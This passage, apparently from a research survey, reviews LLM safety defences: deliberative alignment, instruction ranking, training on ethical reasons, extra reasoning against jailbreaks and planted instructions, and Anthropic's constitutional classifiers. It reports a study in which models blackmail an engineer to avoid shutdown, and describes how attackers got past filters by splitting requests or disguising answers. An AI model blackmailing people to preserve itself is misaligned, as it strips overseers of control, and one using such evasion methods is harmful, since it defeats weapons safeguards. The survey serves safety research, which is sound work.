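Deliberative alignment trains a model to consider the relevant safety rules before it answers. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, a strong reasoning model first receives a request together with the rules and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model, or the same one, then trains on the request, reasoning and answer without being shown the rules, so it has to learn to recall them. *STAR-1* (2025) applied the method with about 1,000 training examples, based on eight categories of harm and the published usage policies of AI companies.

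Other methods supply the rules when the model is in use. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) introduces helpfulness rules first and safety rules near the end of the reasoning, followed by a check against all of them. This reduced safety violations while adding little text.

Ranking instructions and reasoning over rules both make harmlessness depend more, by design, on following instructions. The argument for this is that the ability attackers exploit becomes a defence. An attacker can usually write in the user's message but not in the system message, so a model that gives the system message priority can be very good at following instructions without being easy to misuse. The defence might also improve with model size, since *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* compared teacher models of several sizes and found that the larger ones gave safer answers when they had the rules.

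The objection to these defences is that harmlessness still depends on instructions. In the safety test by Guo and colleagues, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system prompt contained a safety policy written for the type of harm being tested. This large gain depends on someone writing the right policy and nobody removing it. A model that reliably obeys the system prompt will also obey a hostile one, as GPT-4 did in *DecodingTrust*, unless a higher-ranked rule forbids it. OpenAI's current ranking puts the company's own messages above those of developers who build on its models, but that doesn't help with downloadable models, where whoever runs the model writes every message.

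This objection applies less to deliberative alignment, because deleting the prompt does not delete rules the model has learned. But the model must still recognise which rule applies to a disguised request. The paper attributes the unsafe behaviour that remains after training to the base model, so the new reasoning evidently does not replace everything the model learned earlier. These methods probably remove the simplest way of disabling a safety norm, but an attacker can still try to make the norm seem irrelevant.

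It is unknown whether either kind of training helps larger models more. The two OpenAI studies each trained a single model, and a comparison of teacher models provides little evidence about how well student models of different sizes resist attacks.

### Teaching reasons or teaching cases

Safety training may also generalise better if it teaches why some behaviour is right. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional situations in which a model working on its own could achieve its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

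Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on similar situations in which the assistant behaved well. They then trained it on answers that also explained the ethical reasons for that behaviour. Finally, they trained it on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice.

| Training added | Amount of text, in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
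| Similar situations, good behaviour only | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar situations, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice resembled the test much less than the other training data did, but it worked as well as 28 times as much text about similar situations. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader assessment of misaligned behaviour, while training on near-copies of the test did not improve results on that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training data.

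The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered most. The team had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. Without this step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not target blackmail. Improvements from this kind of training also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

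The tests measure a model's own conduct, not its response to jailbreaks, so they bear on jailbreaks only indirectly. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly against a specific jailbreak, as *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* did. Attacks that nobody has trained against are the harder problem. A model that has learned reasons for its conduct might handle them better, but the experiments don't test this.

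Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that the norms still depended on context. Role-play attacks exploit a similar weakness by giving the model another character to play. The researchers also say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods work at different scales.

### More reasoning before an answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether letting two such models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, write more steps makes them harder to attack.

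In one experiment, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked part of the prompt, which the attacker filled with examples of wrong answers. Longer attacks worked better, but at any fixed length their success rate approached zero as the models reasoned more. On some tasks the success rate first rose, probably because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern at all. The surveys of released models give weak evidence of the same rise and fall with model size.

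The results for harmful requests were less consistent. The models resisted 35 known jailbreaks better with more reasoning. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests, but their success rate reached 25% when the researchers reworded the requests, and more reasoning did not clearly help. It also did not help against an automated attacker that could rephrase requests freely. Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguity, since it was often unclear whether answering the reworded requests broke any rule. More reasoning can help a model apply a rule only if the rule is clear about what it forbids.

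Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11 attempts for each success at the lowest level and about 23 at the highest. They needed 16 to 17 at the three levels in between, so resistance did not rise steadily with more reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar split in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When they let QwQ-32B write up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 100, the share of planted instructions that it ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Refusals of plainly harmful requests hardly changed in any model. The researchers explain that the prompt in the first test included an instruction to ignore planted instructions, and more reasoning helped the model notice and follow it. Longer reasoning therefore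 specifically strengthens harmlessness that depends on instructions.

More reasoning can even be a weakness if attackers can read it. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the chance that L tokens reveal something is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If the risk per token is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. The real risk per token is unlikely to be constant, but measured risk also rose with length. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning as well as the answer, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. The models' robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points. Hiding the reasoning helps, although attackers can sometimes extract it.

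McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, studied models that process images and concluded that extra reasoning mainly helps models that are already fairly robust. An instruction to ignore text in an image made the most robust model much harder to attack. It had no effect on a moderately robust model, and it made the least robust one easier to attack. They argue that a model must be able to follow instructions on attacked inputs before a safety instruction can help. They report that model size does not explain their results.

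So the benefit of reasoning seems to depend more on earlier training and clear rules than on size. Zaremba and colleagues also cite a finding that models pretrained with more computation tend to be less robust on jailbreak tests. Pretraining computation is not the same as size, but the finding gives no reason to expect that enlarging a model will improve its robustness the way more reasoning can.

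### Filters outside the model

The defences described so far try to change what the model writes. A filter can stop a harmful answer even after a jailbreak has worked on the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic fine-tuned language models to filter inputs and outputs. They listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a model generate examples of both, and trained the filters on those examples. The output filter checks each token as it appears and can cut off an answer midway.

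In the first test, an estimated 183 active attackers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No single attack drew out answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. Many-shot jailbreaking was not among the successful strategies. But the protected model in this test was unusable in practice, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

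A later version was much less intrusive. In an automated test about chemical weapons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of attacks without filters and more than 95% with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running costs rose by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was larger for harmless questions about chemistry.

In another comparison, the model's own safety training made little difference. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, a model without safety training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time, and one with it about 14%. An input filter cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output filter cut it to 0.5%. The attackers had designed their prompts for a system with filters, and many had softened their questions to get past them, which may explain why safety training helped so little.

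Sharma and colleagues also trained filters of five sizes on the same amount of data, and the larger ones were consistently more robust. This is one of the few controlled comparisons of size in this field, and it favours the defender. Howe and colleagues similarly found that larger classifiers need fewer examples to learn to resist attacks.

Attackers later got round these filters by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made no sense without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a filter that checks the question and answer together. To reduce computing costs, they then added a first check that uses less computation and passes only suspicious conversations to the full filter. In the final system, this first check uses the protected model's internal activity.

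That design partly meets Wei and colleagues' call for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model, because a check on the model's internal activity can use whatever information the model has extracted from the text.

The table compares the four systems. A serious weakness is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight questions about weapons in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

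| System | Model protected | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| Question and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| With a cheap first check | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

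The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. The final system also has the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If the system were exactly as weak as the one before it, attackers would find about 1.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none nearly half the time. The evidence that it is more robust than the earliest filters is stronger but not conclusive.

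Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic from December 2025 without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. Not all of these refusals were necessarily mistakes, since some users may really have been asking about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but in their own comparison the earlier filters refused only 0.073%, so refusals fell by less than that contrast suggests.

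No attack in the paid programme got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system, despite more than 1,700 hours of attempts. The third system had passed the same test, yet experts outside the programme broke it with substantial effort and automated tools. Such filters make attacks difficult and often worsen the answers that attackers get. Two attacks that evaded the earlier filters cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. But filters cover only the subjects their developers choose, and they don't protect models that people download and run themselves.

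### Why tests of deployed systems cannot isolate size

Companies publish safety results for new models in reports called system cards, and government institutes test the models too. These results describe a whole system, including its training, the rules in its prompt, its reasoning time and the filters around it. Each of these can change the outcome while the number of parameters stays the same, as training and a written policy did for GPT-5-Mini and filters did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the results in two system cards differed by as much, a reader could not tell whether model size contributed. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed longer to break a newer system, which the institute linked to additional safeguards.

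Anthropic also changed the questions and payments between its tests, and the systems it compared protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues do not think the change of model mattered much, because in earlier work the strength of the whole system had depended mostly on its filters. If they are right, a test of a well-filtered system would reveal little about the effect of its model's size, even if the company published that size.
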